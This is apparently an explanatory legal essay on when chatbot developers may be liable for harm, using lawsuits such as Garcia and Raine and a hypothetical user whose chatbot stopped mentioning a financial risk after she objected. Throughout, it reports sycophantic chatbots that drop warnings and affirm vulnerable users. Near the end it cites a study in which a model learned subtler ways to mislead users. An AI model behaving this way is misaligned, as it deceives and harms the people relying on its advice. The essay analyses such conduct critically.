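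Some of her other claims did involve a state of mind. To hold Google liable for aiding the company, she had to allege that Google actually knew about the defect, and the court found her allegations about Google's internal research sufficient. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct did not meet Florida's test for outrageousness and was not directed at her, rather than for lack of intention.

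The company also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" this at such an early stage. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

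### Tailoring as a design defect

Although nobody at the developer wrote the reply that left out Mara's warning, the developer chose the model's training data, rewards and tests, and the deployer chose its instructions and perhaps a memory feature. If the model tends to drop warnings when users object, it had that tendency before Mara typed anything. She can therefore complain about the product's design rather than about an opinion in the reply.

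The argument that excessive agreement is a design defect is weaker than the one in *Garcia*. A court can establish that an app has no age check without reading any conversations, but it must judge the content of the replies to find that the app agrees too much. The *Garcia* ruling does not settle whether a tendency to agree is a defect in the app or just a pattern in its expressions.

Lawsuits against OpenAI raise this question more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself that April. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers blame features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", including a memory of intimate details and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The lawyers allege that OpenAI replaced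 a rule against discussing self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. They also allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages but never ended a chat, and that Altman hurried the model's launch though he knew that safety testing was insufficient.

The Raines' lawyers attribute an intention to the company and knowledge to its chief executive, but they do not allege that either intended Adam to die. Their main claims, strict liability and negligence, do not require proof of intention. A defendant's state of mind can still increase the damages, because the family also seeks punitive damages, which California generally reserves for malice, oppression or fraud.

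In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied liability, attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In February 2026, an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, 2026) grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others and paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. The order did not address whether ChatGPT was defective. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the state's Judicial Council then ordered the suits to be coordinated in San Francisco.

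One of the twelve cases is closer to Mara's, because the plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, is alive and suing for harm to himself. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers call the harm "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices". On this description, OpenAI chose the design deliberately and could have predicted the harm, but need not have wanted it.

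In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines' lawyers say GPT-4o fails both tests. Under the first, Mara could argue that people expect an adviser not to stop mentioning a serious risk just because they dislike hearing about it. Under the second, she could propose a safer design that keeps such warnings and changes only their tone. The developer might answer that users find repeated warnings annoying, but it would have to explain why avoiding that annoyance matters more than protecting their savings.

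### Deceptive and unfair practices

Consumer-protection law concerns how a business treats its customers, whether or not its product is defective. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Only the government can enforce the Act, but many states have similar statutes that let customers sue.

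Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, partly under the state's consumer-protection law (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It accuses the company of knowingly releasing and marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Florida has yet to prove that the company knew of these risks. The deceptive-practices claim concerns what the company told the public, so it could succeed even if nobody at the company wanted users to be harmed.

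Mara's claim would depend heavily on how the small company advertised its chatbot. If it promised impartial career advice, the chatbot's tendency to drop unwelcome warnings could make that promise deceptive, even if the company believed it. She would have a weaker case if the company advertised a cheerful companion. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not help the company much, because it does not tell users that the chatbot may drop a warning when they object to it. It is less clear whether she could reasonably have avoided the injury. She could have asked an accountant, but people use such products partly so that they don't have to consult one.

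### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and resulting harm. In a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it had such a duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him. That defence would be weaker against Mara, because she told the chatbot what she was planning, and a company offering career advice can foresee that some users will follow it.

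Mara's main difficulty is that her loss was purely financial. US courts generally do not award damages for such losses in product liability cases, and they often refuse them in negligence cases unless the parties had a special relationship, such as that between a client and a professional adviser. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial loss. The plaintiffs in *Garcia* and *Raine* do not face this obstacle, because their cases involve deaths. Consumer-protection law is therefore probably Mara's best route, followed by negligence if she can show that the chatbot took on the role of an adviser.

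Mara would also have to choose whom to sue. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a blog post on *Garcia*, Goldman thinks the court's reasoning may affect any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product. If so, Mara could sue the developer over the model's tendencies, as well as the small company over its instructions and advertising.

### Would Mara have invested anyway?

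The manufacturer of a defective product is liable only for harm that the defect caused. The usual test compares what happened with what would have happened without the defect. For Mara, this means comparing the chatbot she used with one that kept its warning, not with no chatbot at all.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in Mara's position invest after receiving replies like hers, that 30 would have invested if the replies had kept the warning, and that the tailoring deterred nobody who would otherwise have invested. Then 20 of the 50 investors invested because of the tailoring. The chance that Mara is one of them is 40%, which is below the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If only 20 would have invested with the warning in place, the chance rises to 60% and she meets the standard. An experiment could estimate these figures for people like her, although a court would also hear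 about her friend, her savings and her dislike of her job.

The Raines' lawyers allege that the defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is California's test for causation. Several causes can each be a substantial factor, so the friend's encouragement would not by itself defeat Mara's claim. But a plaintiff who would have suffered the same harm anyway normally cannot meet the test.

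Liability also depends on why the business failed. If the friend left with the money and she could not recover it because she had no written agreement, her loss is the one the missing warning would have addressed. If the business failed because a larger competitor opened next door, an agreement might have made no difference. The tailored replies may still have caused her to invest, but a court could decide that her loss was too remote from the flaw in them.

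Under Florida law, as the *Garcia* court explains, a plaintiff who already knew about a danger usually cannot blame a missing warning for the harm. Mara knew about the missing agreement but did not know that the chatbot tended to drop warnings when users objected, so her claim should be about the failure to disclose that tendency.

A court may also reduce her damages if she was careless. If she lost $100,000 and was 40% at fault, she would receive $60,000. If she was 60% at fault, she would still receive $40,000 in California, but in Florida she would usually receive nothing. Her decision to invest would not automatically excuse the companies, because the danger of advice is that people may act on it.

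### Do these rules catch too much?

A rule based on effects could make ordinary persuasion unlawful, because persuasion also leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. It could also discourage useful personalisation. If developers must pay when a user loses money on a business a chatbot encouraged, but gain nothing when another user's business succeeds, they have a reason to make chatbots discourage everyone from starting one. People who would have been right to leave their jobs would then get worse advice, and they would not sue over it.

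The existing rules contain some protection against this. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and one of California's design tests counts benefits as well as dangers. The EU's ban requires an improper technique and significant harm in addition to an effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban does not apply because the discomfort of stopping is not significant harm. A philosopher might still call that manipulation. Because the rule depends on consequences, a company may not know whether the ban covers its product until it has estimated what its users are likely to do.

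Supporters of effect-based rules can reply that developers control the design. A developer can inspect the training data and test the model on thousands of other users, which Mara cannot do, and it can pay for repairs by charging all its customers slightly more. This is a better reason than the difficulty of proving intention, which is overstated because company documents sometimes show what people wanted.

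Developers' control over their models is imperfect, however. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data, the model learned subtler ways to mislead people about bookings. A rule based on effects alone would come close to treating every harmful reply as the developer's choice, which would be unfair. The Commission's exception for incidental manipulation avoids this because it depends partly on the provider's precautions. This makes the ban work rather like negligence law, but with much larger penalties.

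The developer of Mara's chatbot could have taken a sensible precaution with little loss of personalisation. It could have trained the model to adapt its tone as freely as before, but to mention a serious unresolved risk again when a user was about to act. A developer that had tested such a change and found that it worked would have a good defence to most of the claims described here, even if some users still lost their savings.
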